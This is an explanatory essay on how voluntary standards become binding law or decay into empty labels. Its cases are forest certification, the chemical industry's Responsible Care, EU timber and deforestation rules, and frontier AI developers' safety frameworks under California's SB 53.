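# When voluntary AI safety standards become binding and when they decay into labels

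## What a voluntary standard is, and how it can become law or lose its meaning

A voluntary standard is a written rule for conduct that a firm may adopt or refuse without breaking the law. Trade associations, campaign groups, governments and individual companies write these standards, often years before any legislature takes an interest. Some later become law. Others survive as labels that give buyers almost no information about how a firm behaves, and a few become both law and empty formality.

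A pack of printer paper may carry the tree logo of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a membership body that sets rules for managing forests. No law required the paper company to seek the logo, but to use it, the company needs chain-of-custody certification, which tracks the wood through the supply chain. FSC's *What's in a label?* describes three versions of the logo. "FSC 100%" means that all the material came from certified forests, and "FSC Recycled" means that the material is recycled. "FSC Mix" can include wood from uncertified forests if it has passed a screen meant to lower the risk of five harmful practices.

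The AI company Anthropic makes a different kind of promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out which abilities in an AI model would call for stronger precautions and how the company plans to respond. Anthropic calls it "our voluntary framework", and no law obliged the company to write the first version in 2023. FSC wrote the rules for the paper and an outside certifier checked that they were followed, whereas Anthropic wrote its own rules, its board approves any change, and its staff do most of the checking.

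Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Laws usually define them by computing power and revenue. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A frontier AI safety framework is a document that states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight named conditions under which they would stop developing a model. One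 of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a chemical or biological weapon.

### Who writes, who checks, who punishes

A standard needs someone to write it, someone to adopt it, someone to check compliance, and someone to act when a firm falls short. The legal scholar Errol Meidinger (2000), in *Incorporation of "Private" Environmental Certification Systems in Formal Legal Systems*, pointed out that a scheme like the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) closely resembles a small government. It has a general assembly in which economic, environmental and social interests hold equal shares of the vote. Its certifiers act as judges when they decide whether a forest qualifies, and as police when they monitor it afterwards. But the scheme can't order forest owners to take part or punish those who refuse, and its most severe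 sanction is to withdraw a certificate.

Companies can feel compelled to adopt even a voluntary standard. Meidinger reported that company officials often told interviewers they had "no real choice" about environmental certification, because customers demanded it or because they feared bad publicity or tighter regulation.

AI frameworks mostly lack this division of labour. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that the developers design the commitments, define the risks and pick the evaluation criteria. They also revise the commitments on their own authority.

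Companies have an interest in blurring the terms used for checking whether a standard is met, so the definitions matter. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the glossary of the two main international standards bodies, classifies statements by who makes them. A declaration is a firm's own statement that it meets a standard. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, site or organisation meets the standard. The third party must be independent of the firm and have no stake as a user of the product. If a firm hires a consultant it controls, ISO/IEC count the consultant's work as the firm's own, so the statement is still a declaration.

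Accreditation is the checking and licensing of the certifiers themselves. ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* describes it as the answer to the question of who certifies the certifiers.

The international glossary uses "attestation" for all of these statements, including self-declarations. For AI, the useful sense is narrower: a signed statement by an outside party that a stated claim about a firm or system is true, within a stated scope. The scope limits what an attestation establishes. For example, about once a year Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could truthfully attest that every risk report went through the right steps and have no opinion on whether the reports were correct.

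It is too early to expect a mature system of AI certification. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) interviewed experts from fields including aerospace, medical devices and cybersecurity, and found that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) argues that principles, standards and testing methods have to come first. Many AI standards were still in draft at the time.

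### Five routes into law

A voluntary standard hardens when it, or its content, becomes a binding requirement, which a public authority or court can enforce against a firm whether or not the firm agreed to it. This can happen in at least five ways.

1. Lawmakers copy the standard's content. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) opened in 1971, it quickly turned a large batch of private safety standards into regulations, and Bolivia later adopted forestry rules almost identical to FSC's, Meidinger reports.
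2. Lawmakers accept the standard as proof of compliance. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a system that meets an officially listed European standard enjoys a presumption that it meets the legal duties which that standard covers.
3. Lawmakers make a firm keep its own published promise. SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and "comply with" a safety framework, on pain of a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.
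4. A buyer or a government makes the standard a condition of sale or access. Ford told its suppliers to get at least one site certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, and the Brazilian state of Acre made FSC certification a condition of practising forestry there.
5. A court treats the standard as the measure of reasonable care. In *Japp v Virgin Holidays Ltd*, a claim that turned on safety standards in Barbados, the English Court of Appeal cited an earlier ruling that British Standards set the relevant standard in the UK although they are non-binding, because they represent "the consensus of professional opinion and practical experience".

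These routes differ greatly in how much choice they leave firms. Once a regulator has copied a rule into its regulations, firms must follow it. A presumption of conformity leaves the standard itself optional, since a firm can try to prove compliance another way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still calls the codes of practice under the AI Act "voluntary tools".

Lawmakers can also accept a certificate as evidence without treating it as proof. The EU's timber rules required due diligence, which meant that firms had to look for risks in their own operations or supply chains, act on them and keep records. A certificate counted only as evidence of low risk. *Human Rights Due Diligence and Evolution of Voluntary Sustainability Standards* (2023) reports that certified firms were disappointed to have paid for certification and still have no guarantee of compliance.

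Ford's condition rests on a contract, so it is not strictly a binding requirement. A supplier can refuse it and lose Ford as a customer. Acre's condition is binding, because a forester cannot refuse it and keep cutting trees in the state.

The court route reaches furthest because courts can apply a voluntary standard to firms that never adopted it. Meidinger gives the example of a company that legally logs a steep slope, which then slumps, damages a road and causes a car accident. The injured driver could cite an FSC rule against such logging as evidence of carelessness, even if the company had never applied for FSC certification. In Canada, firms can defend themselves against some environmental charges by showing that they took reasonable care, and at least one Ontario court has treated the lack of an industry certificate as a failure of that defence.

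SB 53 is unusual because the state requires a safety framework but leaves most of its content to the company. The California Legislature explained in the bill's findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently. A company may rewrite its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic states that it handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents wherever they exceed or differ from its own policy, so the voluntary policy it is known for and the text California can enforce may be different documents.

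### How a standard goes hollow

Decoupling is a gap between a firm's policy or certificate and its actual conduct. Certification is hollow when people maintain a certificate or label that no longer distinguishes good conduct from bad. Decoupling can be a single firm's failing, but hollowness is a property of the label and can develop even when every holder fully complies with the rules.

Competition between labels is one reason a standard can lose its meaning, since shoppers can hardly be expected to compare the rules behind each one. In the 1990s, a forest owner who found FSC too demanding could turn to the American Forest and Paper Association's programme, which Meidinger judged somewhat less protective, and some public forest agencies did. Companies also set up their own schemes. According to the 2023 chapter on due diligence, such in-house programmes have displaced certification in cocoa,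 and they can be less strict, less transparent and free of outside checks.

Meidinger wrote that certification appeals to governments partly because the regulated firms pay the inspectors. This arrangement also gives inspectors a reason to be lenient, because a certifier that refuses too many certificates may run out of customers. An inspector paid by the firm under inspection can still meet the international definition of a third party, which depends on who controls the checker and who uses the product. Anthropic requires that its external risk reviewers hold no financial interest in the company and says they should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue and reputation, which still permits substantial dependence.

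A standard can also require the wrong thing. FSC sets performance standards, which concern what happens in the forest. ISO 14001 is a management-system standard, which requires a policy, a plan, monitoring and continuous improvement. Critics have long argued over whether improving the management system should be enough, or whether the firm should have to show that its environmental performance has improved. If a better management system is enough, a factory can earn the certificate by improving its paperwork while polluting as much as before.

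Revision is harder to judge, because good standards also change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4, five of them from 2026. Anthropic keeps a public changelog, but its entry for the complete rewrite of February 2026 is only two sentences and a link to a fuller explanation, so outsiders have to look beyond the changelog to learn which promises disappeared. Titles change too. Meta's Frontier AI Framework is now the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, according to the reference list of *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026).

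Finally, a firm that breaks its commitment may face no penalty. Meidinger had the impression, from talking to people who knew the field, that certification schemes had rarely imposed sanctions. He cited a study of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, which found that members had cut their pollution no faster than non-members and possibly more slowly. The study suggested that some poor performers may have joined to hide their poor records.

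Sixteen AI companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories that had published none, and the pledge carried no legal penalty for this. Even companies that do publish are hard to hold to their commitments when the wording is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that readers could hardly tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54%, triple the median.

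### Binding is one question, substance is another

Whether a standard is legally binding and whether it changes conduct are separate questions, and all four combinations exist.

| | Changes conduct | Changes little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | Safety rules in aerospace and nuclear power | OSHA's ban on ice in drinking water |
| Not legally binding | The Soy Moratorium | Responsible Care in the 1990s |

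The ice rule is the best argument for asking separately whether a standard becomes law and whether it still serves its purpose. OSHA took the rule from a private standard written when all ice came from frozen lakes and rivers. By 1971 the danger had gone, but the rule still became federal law. Anyone who measured success by how many voluntary standards became law would have counted it as a success.

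The Soy Moratorium, which began as a pledge by traders not to buy soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon, supports the opposite conclusion. The 2023 chapter credits it with strong mechanisms for keeping non-compliant soy off the market. Satellite images also made cheating visible. The aerospace and nuclear entry is less certain than it looks. CDEI note that accidents are extremely rare in both fields, where strict rules apply, but this does not show how much the rules contributed.

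Hollow standards are sometimes deliberate. An industry can use a modest voluntary standard to reduce demand for a stricter law, a tactic known as pre-emption by self-regulation. Even a hollow standard may serve that purpose for as long as lawmakers believe the standard works.

SB 53 belongs in the top row, but which column it belongs in is still open. During the bill's passage, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis. This made the duty cheaper to break but no less binding. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits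 or a clear statement of who makes the decision.

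## Does self-regulation invite a law or prevent one? Models and experiments

Firms often spend money on standards that no law requires. Customers may give them little reason to do so. The political economist Neil Malhotra, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), pointed to evidence that shoppers watch prices and care little about corporate responsibility. He and two colleagues proposed that the motive is political, because a firm that goes beyond the law may persuade citizens, activists and politicians that a stricter law is unnecessary. Other researchers expect voluntary standards to make a stricter law more likely, because legislators can see from a voluntary standard that a rule works, and the firms that follow it may want the same rule for their competitors.

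### The arithmetic of pre-emption

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model how firms pre-empt laws through self-regulation. Because political action takes money and effort, citizens push for a law only if it would improve enough on what firms already do. Firms can therefore avoid the law by volunteering just enough to make the remaining improvement too small to be worth that money and effort.

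An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose campaigners want a law that forces an industry to cut its pollution by 80%. They value each percentage point at $1 million. A campaign would cost them $30 million and is sure to succeed. Each further percentage point costs the industry more than the last. A 20% cut costs $4 million, a 50% cut $25 million and an 80% cut $64 million.

1. If the industry does nothing, the law would bring the campaigners $80 million of benefit for $30 million of effort. They campaign, and the industry pays $64 million to comply.
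2. If the industry volunteers a 20% cut, the law would still add 60 points, worth $60 million. The campaign is still worth its cost.
3. If the industry volunteers a 50% cut, the law would add only 30 points, worth $30 million. The campaigners would spend as much as they gained, so they stay at home.
4. The industry stops at 50%. It has spent $25 million and saved $39 million.

Maxwell and colleagues contrast the polluting industry, which deters campaigners by making them better off, with an established company, which normally deters newcomers by making the market less attractive to them.

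In the example, the campaigners lose nothing, because a 50% cut without a campaign is worth as much to them as an 80% cut after paying for a $30 million campaign. But people who breathe the air and would never have joined the campaign get a 50% cut instead of the 80% a law would have brought. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, the legal scholars Dana and Nadler (2019) summarise the economic literature as finding that pre-emption can benefit society under certain conditions because it saves the cost of the political process. They add that the benefit may be smaller than a law would have brought and depends on firms doing what they say.

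The cost of organising determines how much the industry has to offer.

| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary cut that deters it | Cost to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 70% | $49 million |
| $30 million | 50% | $25 million |
| $60 million | 20% | $4 million |
| $80 million or more | none | nothing |

A smaller cut is enough to deter a campaign that is less likely to succeed, just as it is for one that is more expensive. If the $30 million campaign had only an even chance of success, a 20% cut would deter it. The table also implies that a voluntary standard can decay without anyone changing their mind about pollution. If campaigners lose members or a government friendlier to the industry takes office, an industry that once had to offer a 50% cut can go back to 20% and still avoid a law.

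Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this against data on toxic chemical releases. They used growth in conservation group membership as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when membership grew. This supports the claim that firms respond to political pressure. It is weaker evidence that self-regulation pre-empts laws, because the firms may also have been responding to greener customers and employees, and a fall in pollution does not show that a law would otherwise have passed.

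### Boycotts with and without a regulator

Campaigners who find legislation too slow can pressure companies directly. Dana and Nadler describe this as a common reason American activists turn from Congress to firms such as McDonald's and Walmart. Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled what happens when activists can boycott a firm, the firm can regulate itself, and a public regulator may or may not be ready to step in.

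A boycott makes self-regulation more likely when there is no regulator, but makes public regulation more likely when there is one. In the published version of *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, firms without an active regulator restrain themselves to avoid or end a boycott, which helps activists and hurts firms. When a regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to avoid public regulation, which helps firms and hurts activists.

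Egorov and Harstad also find that the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. A regulator who thinks the firm may regulate itself has a reason to wait, and so does a firm that thinks the regulator may never act. A voluntary standard can therefore delay public protection by several years, even if a law eventually follows. All of this is theory, and how it applies in practice depends on how ready the regulator is to act, which outsiders can rarely observe.

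### What a pledge does to support for a law

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested the pre-emption argument, that self-regulation weakens demand for a law, on voters, activists and government officials. The study covered six environmental disputes: bluefin tuna, car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides that may harm bees, plastic packaging, and wind turbines that kill birds. Respondents read a short case for and against a strict rule, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna in the United States, and gave their opinion of the rule. They then read that companies had taken voluntary steps, and gave their opinion again.

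Malhotra and colleagues varied whether all the companies in the industry took part or only half, and whether the voluntary steps were ambitious or modest. For tuna, the companies agreed to stay out of 40% or 20% of the waters where the fish live. For cars, the proposed law required 60 miles per gallon, and the companies promised 50 or 40. The researchers considered 40 modest because it was close to what federal rules already required, according to their supporting information.

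Modest programmes reduced support for the strict rule in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry joined. The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a petition on climate change. The table shows the average loss of support on a 100-point scale, using only the first programme each person read about on each issue.

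| Voluntary programme | Audubon supporters | Petition signers |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, ambitious | 20 points | 20 points |
| All companies, modest | 15 points | 12 points |
| Half the companies, ambitious | 6 points | 3 points |
| Half the companies, modest | 4 points | 1 point |

These effects are large for committed environmentalists, who might be expected to distrust corporate promises. A weak promise from every company reduced demand for a law far more than a strong promise from half of them did. An industry that wants to avoid legislation would therefore do better to recruit the last few holdouts than to strengthen the promise. The White House accord of 2026 is a test of this prediction for AI.

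The experiment probably overstates the effect of voluntary programmes. Participants were asked to suppose that the companies had agreed to act, and were told that companies sometimes "do more than what the government requires". They didn't have to judge whether the companies would keep their word, which is the first thing a sceptical activist would question in a real pledge. The gap between full and partial participation also depends somewhat on question order. Audubon supporters who had just read about an industry-wide programme gave almost no credit to one that covered half the industry, while those who read about the half-industry programme first gave it some.

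The sample of officials is the weakest part of the evidence. The researchers emailed about 10,000 officials in 2015 and received 923 completed surveys, then emailed another 10,000 in 2016 and received 608. More than three quarters of the respondents worked in local government, which doesn't decide whether to ban bluefin tuna nationwide. The 1,708 members of the public were more representative of American adults, since the researchers weighted their answers to match the population.

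### When a standard makes a law easier to pass

Dana and Nadler ran two studies whose results seem to contradict this. They asked how corporate practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs affect public support for laws that would make those practices mandatory. People might conclude from the companies' action that the problem is already being handled, or that it needs a law. Dana and Nadler found that an announcement by companies can increase support for legislation, although the effect varied with people's political orientation. They suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

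The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues paired a limited voluntary step with a much stricter rule, such as a promise to avoid some fishing grounds with a total ban on sales. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies were already doing. A voluntary standard could well make the public more willing to accept a law that requires the same thing and less willing to demand a stricter one. This reading is plausible but unconfirmed, because neither team tested both kinds of law on the same people.

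Firms that have already regulated themselves can also gain from a law that binds their rivals. Suppose one of two equal competitors has spent $25 million to cut its pollution by half, while the other has done nothing. A law that requires a 50% cut would cost the leader nothing more and its rival $25 million. A law that requires an 80% cut would cost the leader another $39 million. The leader should therefore lobby for the milder law and against the stricter one. Companies usually call this a level playing field. Dana and Nadler cite research suggesting that some firms exceed legal requirements in the hope of triggering tougher regulation and raising their rivals' costs.

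A working standard also gives legislators evidence that firms can comply. Before anyone has tried a rule, an industry can say that it would be ruinous, and outsiders have trouble proving otherwise. That argument is much weaker once a few firms follow the rule and stay in business. California's lawmakers, for example, pointed to the major AI developers' existing practice when they passed SB 53. A voluntary standard can therefore help bring about the law that the industry meant to prevent. In the earlier example, the industry volunteered a 50% cut so that a $30 million campaign would not be worthwhile. If the success of that cut makes legislators easier to persuade, and the cost of a campaign falls to $20 million, the remaining 30 points are worth campaigning for again.

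Regulators can also single out firms that volunteer. Dana and Nadler mention research in which regulators demand more from firms that have presented themselves as green. A firm that expects this has a reason not to publicize its good conduct, or to avoid such conduct altogether.

### Responsible Care and the problem of who joins

The pre-emption example treats an industry as one firm, but each company would prefer that its competitors pay to protect the industry's reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so individual firms can free-ride on the efforts of others. A trade association that wants to impress legislators with broad participation also has to admit companies with poor records.

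The share of the public with a favourable view of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands, hurt the reputation of them all. Jennifer Nash studied trade associations' environmental codes and found that they appeared only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

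In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Members graded their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but after a decade it had expelled none.

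In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox looked for adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection occurs when the worst firms are the most eager to join, because membership makes them look like everyone else. Moral hazard occurs when firms make less effort after joining, because membership protects them from criticism.

They used the toxic releases that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

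Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable firms and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. King and Lenox read this as adverse selection, but the evidence for that is weaker than it seems. The trade association required all its existing members to take part, so many of them had not chosen Responsible Care for its own sake. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left, and they note that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully.

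The evidence on improvement is worse for Responsible Care, because members improved significantly more slowly than non-members in King and Lenox's main analysis. Toxicity-adjusted pollution across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members' pace barely changed. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, a test that depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They therefore hesitated to say that the programme had done harm, but were more confident that it had not helped its members improve faster. They suggest that it may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

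American nuclear operators had more success with self-regulation, according to the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss. The operators' institute inspected plants and twice gave the federal regulator its own assessment, which in one case led the regulator to order a shutdown. The industry was also smaller, and its companies competed less. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in protecting it.

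From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to obtain third-party certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that a federal report had credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise". But two later studies did not detect an overall benefit from certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and reports no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members' plants with other plants before and after the change, 1,136 plants in all. They found no statistically significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were.

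The original codes suggest one reason. They told firms which management practices to adopt but let each firm set its own targets, so even an honest certifier would have had to pass firms with modest targets as well as ambitious ones. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy the pollution code by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

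## From forest certification to timber and deforestation law

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) started a few years after Responsible Care, with rules about the forest itself and outside auditors to check compliance. Governments then passed laws on the same subject, first against illegal timber and later against deforestation. Most of these laws let importers use a forest certificate as evidence, but almost none accepted it as proof.

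### A council in place of a treaty

FSC exists partly because governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Objections from developing countries were a large part of the reason. Zeitlin and Overdevest (2021), in *Experimentalist interactions*, found that there was still no such treaty more than 25 years later, and that talks on a European one had collapsed in 2013. Environmental groups, timber businesses and community organisations founded FSC in Toronto in October 1993. Its three chambers of members share the vote equally, so timber companies cannot rewrite the rules alone.

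A forest-management certificate covers a particular forest, which an auditor visits and checks against FSC's principles. Every company that takes ownership of the wood after that, from the sawmill to the printer, needs a chain-of-custody certificate if the final product is to carry FSC's logo. Certificates last five years and are listed in a public database, according to ASI (2025), the company that oversees FSC's certifiers.

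In chain-of-custody certification, each company checks its direct supplier. A furniture maker can show who sold it the wood and that the seller was also certified, but may have no record of the forest it came from, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission Notice on the Guidance Document for Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) points out. This keeps the paperwork manageable, but it also lets a dishonest sawmill sell more "certified" wood than it bought, and its customers cannot tell from their own records.

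### Rival labels

Forest owners and timber companies that disliked FSC's rules wrote their own. The American Forest and Paper Association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s. European forest owners followed in 1999 with what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). PEFC endorses national schemes, including SFI, instead of setting a single global rulebook for forests. Together these schemes cover more forest than FSC does.

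Forest ownership strongly influenced which label won in a country. The political scientist Lars Gulbrandsen compared Sweden and Norway in *The Effectiveness of Non-State Governance Schemes* (2005). In Sweden, a few large companies own much of the forest, and they adopted FSC because their foreign customers were asking for it. Swedish family owners walked out of the FSC talks, partly over the Sami people's right to graze reindeer on private land, and built a rival scheme under PEFC. In Norway, family owners hold most of the forest, and their own standard was adopted across almost the whole country.

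Competition brought the two sides' rules closer together. SFI began with companies reporting on themselves, and later added outside audits and a board independent of the trade association. Christine Overdevest argued in *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (2010) that public side-by-side comparisons pushed the industry schemes to tighten their rules. FSC loosened its labeling rules. At first only products made entirely of certified wood could carry its logo, but FSC later let manufacturers mix in other wood, which made the logo far easier for paper mills to use. Certified wood was scarce, so FSC might have made this change even without rivals.

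Governments then began using certification in their own purchasing. In 2004 advisers to the British government judged that an FSC certificate showed timber to be legal and sustainable, while a PEFC or SFI certificate showed only that it was legal. These two rival industry schemes changed their rules within months, because officials had published criteria and government contracts depended on meeting them. Britain accepted both schemes the following year.

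### What happens in certified forests

Well-run forests are the easiest to certify, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified forests would attribute pre-existing differences to certification. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this error.

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does Eco-Certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, matched FSC-certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones and compared how deforestation changed. They found no statistically detectable effect of certification. The result is disappointing for FSC, but it doesn't settle whether certification can reduce deforestation. Owners who earn money from timber already have a reason to keep the land forested, so there may have been little deforestation for certification to prevent.

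Rana and Sills (2018) studied one certified forest in each of three tropical landscapes, in *Does Certification Change the Trajectory of Tree Cover in Working Forests in the Tropics?* They compared each forest with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of uncertified forests whose tree cover had followed the same path before certification, and estimated the certificate's effect from any gap that opened afterwards. In 2012, the last year of the data, all three certified forests lost less tree cover than their controls. Only one was a fairly clear success, because the difference in another could easily have been chance and the third had done worse than its control for several years before 2012.

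*Do Forest-Management Plans and FSC Certification Help Avoid Deforestation in the Congo Basin?* (Tritsch et al., 2020) found that deforestation between 2000 and 2010 was 74% lower in logging concessions with an approved management plan than in those without one. National law requires these plans, and FSC expects its certificate holders to have one, so some of the apparent benefit of the voluntary label may come from obeying a law that other loggers ignore.

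The best result for FSC came from a camera study in *Nature*. Zwerts and colleagues (2024) collected 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species from 14 logging concessions in western equatorial Africa, and found that cameras recorded mammals more often in certified concessions than in uncertified ones. The gap was widest for animals heavier than 10 kilograms and for threatened species such as forest elephants and gorillas. Rodents and other small species made up a larger share of the animals in uncertified concessions. A plausible explanation is that hunters travel on logging roads, and FSC expects companies to control access and hunting.

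The camera study compared already certified concessions with uncertified ones. It could not show how many elephants the two groups had before certification, so better companies or richer forests may explain some of the gap. Still, the gap is large, and it is in something FSC tries to change. It is also compatible with the weak results on deforestation, because satellites measure tree cover and a forest can lose most of its large animals while its canopy stays intact.

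### Laws against illegal timber

The US Congress was the first to act against imports of illegal timber. In 2008 it extended the Lacey Act, an older law against wildlife trafficking, to cover plants. Anyone who imports or trades timber taken in violation of a foreign country's laws now commits an offence. The penalty depends on what the offender knew and whether they took "due care" to avoid illegal wood. Importers must also declare the species and the country of origin. Officials were receiving more than 3,400 declarations a week when Zeitlin and Overdevest wrote. Prosecutions were rare and expensive, and most began with a tip-off from a competitor, a whistle-blower or a campaign group.

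Congress legislated on the same subject as FSC but left out most of FSC's standard. An FSC auditor checks whether a forest is well managed, while a Lacey Act prosecutor checks only whether someone broke the law of the country where the trees grew. Timber from a badly managed forest can therefore enter the United States freely if local law allowed the logging. The lower standard was politically easier because developing countries had blocked a treaty that would have set rules for managing their forests, but could hardly object in the same way to foreigners enforcing the laws those countries had written themselves.

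The EU did much the same in its Timber Regulation of 2010. It banned illegal timber and required due diligence from the operator, meaning the firm that first puts the wood on the EU market. A similar duty appears in the rules on mineral supply chains. Zeitlin and Overdevest describe three ways to comply:

1. The operator could buy timber with an export licence from a country that had signed a timber agreement with the EU. These are known as FLEGT licences, after the EU's programme on forest law enforcement, governance and trade.
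2. It could run its own due diligence system.
3. It could use a system supplied by an outside monitoring organisation that the EU had recognised.

Few firms chose the third option. Monitoring organisations had to report major failures to the authorities, and an official at NEPCon, a Danish organisation that offered the service, said companies felt they were "inviting 'law enforcement' in". The same organisations reported helping thousands of companies build their own systems. Companies were evidently willing to pay for outside advice, but much less willing to pay for monitoring by an outsider who might report them.

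Enforcement began slowly, and illegal timber could enter through countries that had not yet set up an authority or penalties. Enforcement increased after the European Commission took legal action against those countries. Zeitlin and Overdevest report that checks rose from 388 to 805 and penalties from 5 to 65 between the second half of 2017 and a similar period in 2018. By the end of 2018, the German authority had inspected the 200 largest importers, which brought in more than 70% of the country's regulated wood by value.

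Most of the enforcement concerned poor due diligence, which is far easier to prove than the illegal felling of a particular tree in Myanmar. In 2019 the officials' expert group recommended concentrating on it. The advice was practical, but it exposed a binding law to a problem that critics had long seen in management-system standards. An inspector who mainly examines a company's procedures can end up approving illegal timber because the paperwork is good.

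There is some evidence that the laws changed what companies bought. Chinese factories process a lot of wood for export to America and Europe. Tropical hardwood fell from 61% of China's sawnwood imports in 2000–2005 to 22% in 2011–2015. Chinese firms also paid more per unit for legally verified timber. Zeitlin and Overdevest think the foreign laws played a significant part, but they acknowledge that natural tropical timber was becoming scarce and that campaigners were still finding Chinese companies involved in illegal logging in Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands.

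### From legal timber to land without deforestation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023), usually called the Deforestation Regulation, requires more than legal production. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soya and wood, and many products made from them. Operators may sell these goods in the EU only if producers followed local law and did not use land converted from forest to farmland after 2020. For wood, the harvest must also not have degraded the forest. Beef from a ranch cleared from forest in 2022 is therefore illegal to sell in the EU, even if the local government permitted the clearing.

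The operator must supply coordinates for every plot of land where the commodity grew. Any deforestation on a plot excludes everything from that plot. Before selling the goods, the operator files a statement that it has done its due diligence and found no more than a negligible risk, and it is legally responsible for that statement. Each year national authorities must check at least 1% of operators that source from low-risk countries, 3% for standard-risk countries and 9% for high-risk ones. If authorities chose firms at random, an importer subject to the 3% minimum would be checked about once every 33 years. They are supposed to pick the riskier firms, so honest ones may wait longer.

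The law entered into force in June 2023, but no company has yet had to comply. Legislators postponed the compliance date by a year in December 2024 and by another year in December 2025, during a wider EU retreat on sustainability rules. At the end of October 2026, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test as palm oil giants risk violations* (2026) still gave 30 December 2026 as the starting date. That date applies to large and medium firms. Micro and small firms have until 30 June 2027, according to BPMA's *EUDR May 2026 Updates* (2026).

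The second postponement came with lighter duties. The amending text, published by the Council of the European Union, exempts very small producers in low-risk countries from filing a due diligence statement. Firms further down the chain now mostly only have to collect and keep information. In its *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026), the European Commission expects these and other changes to cut companies' annual compliance costs by about 75%. The Commission proposed no further amendments to the main legal text. The World Resources Institute welcomed that decision in *European Commission Delivers Clear Plan to Advance EUDR Implementation* (2026) as an end to months of speculation.

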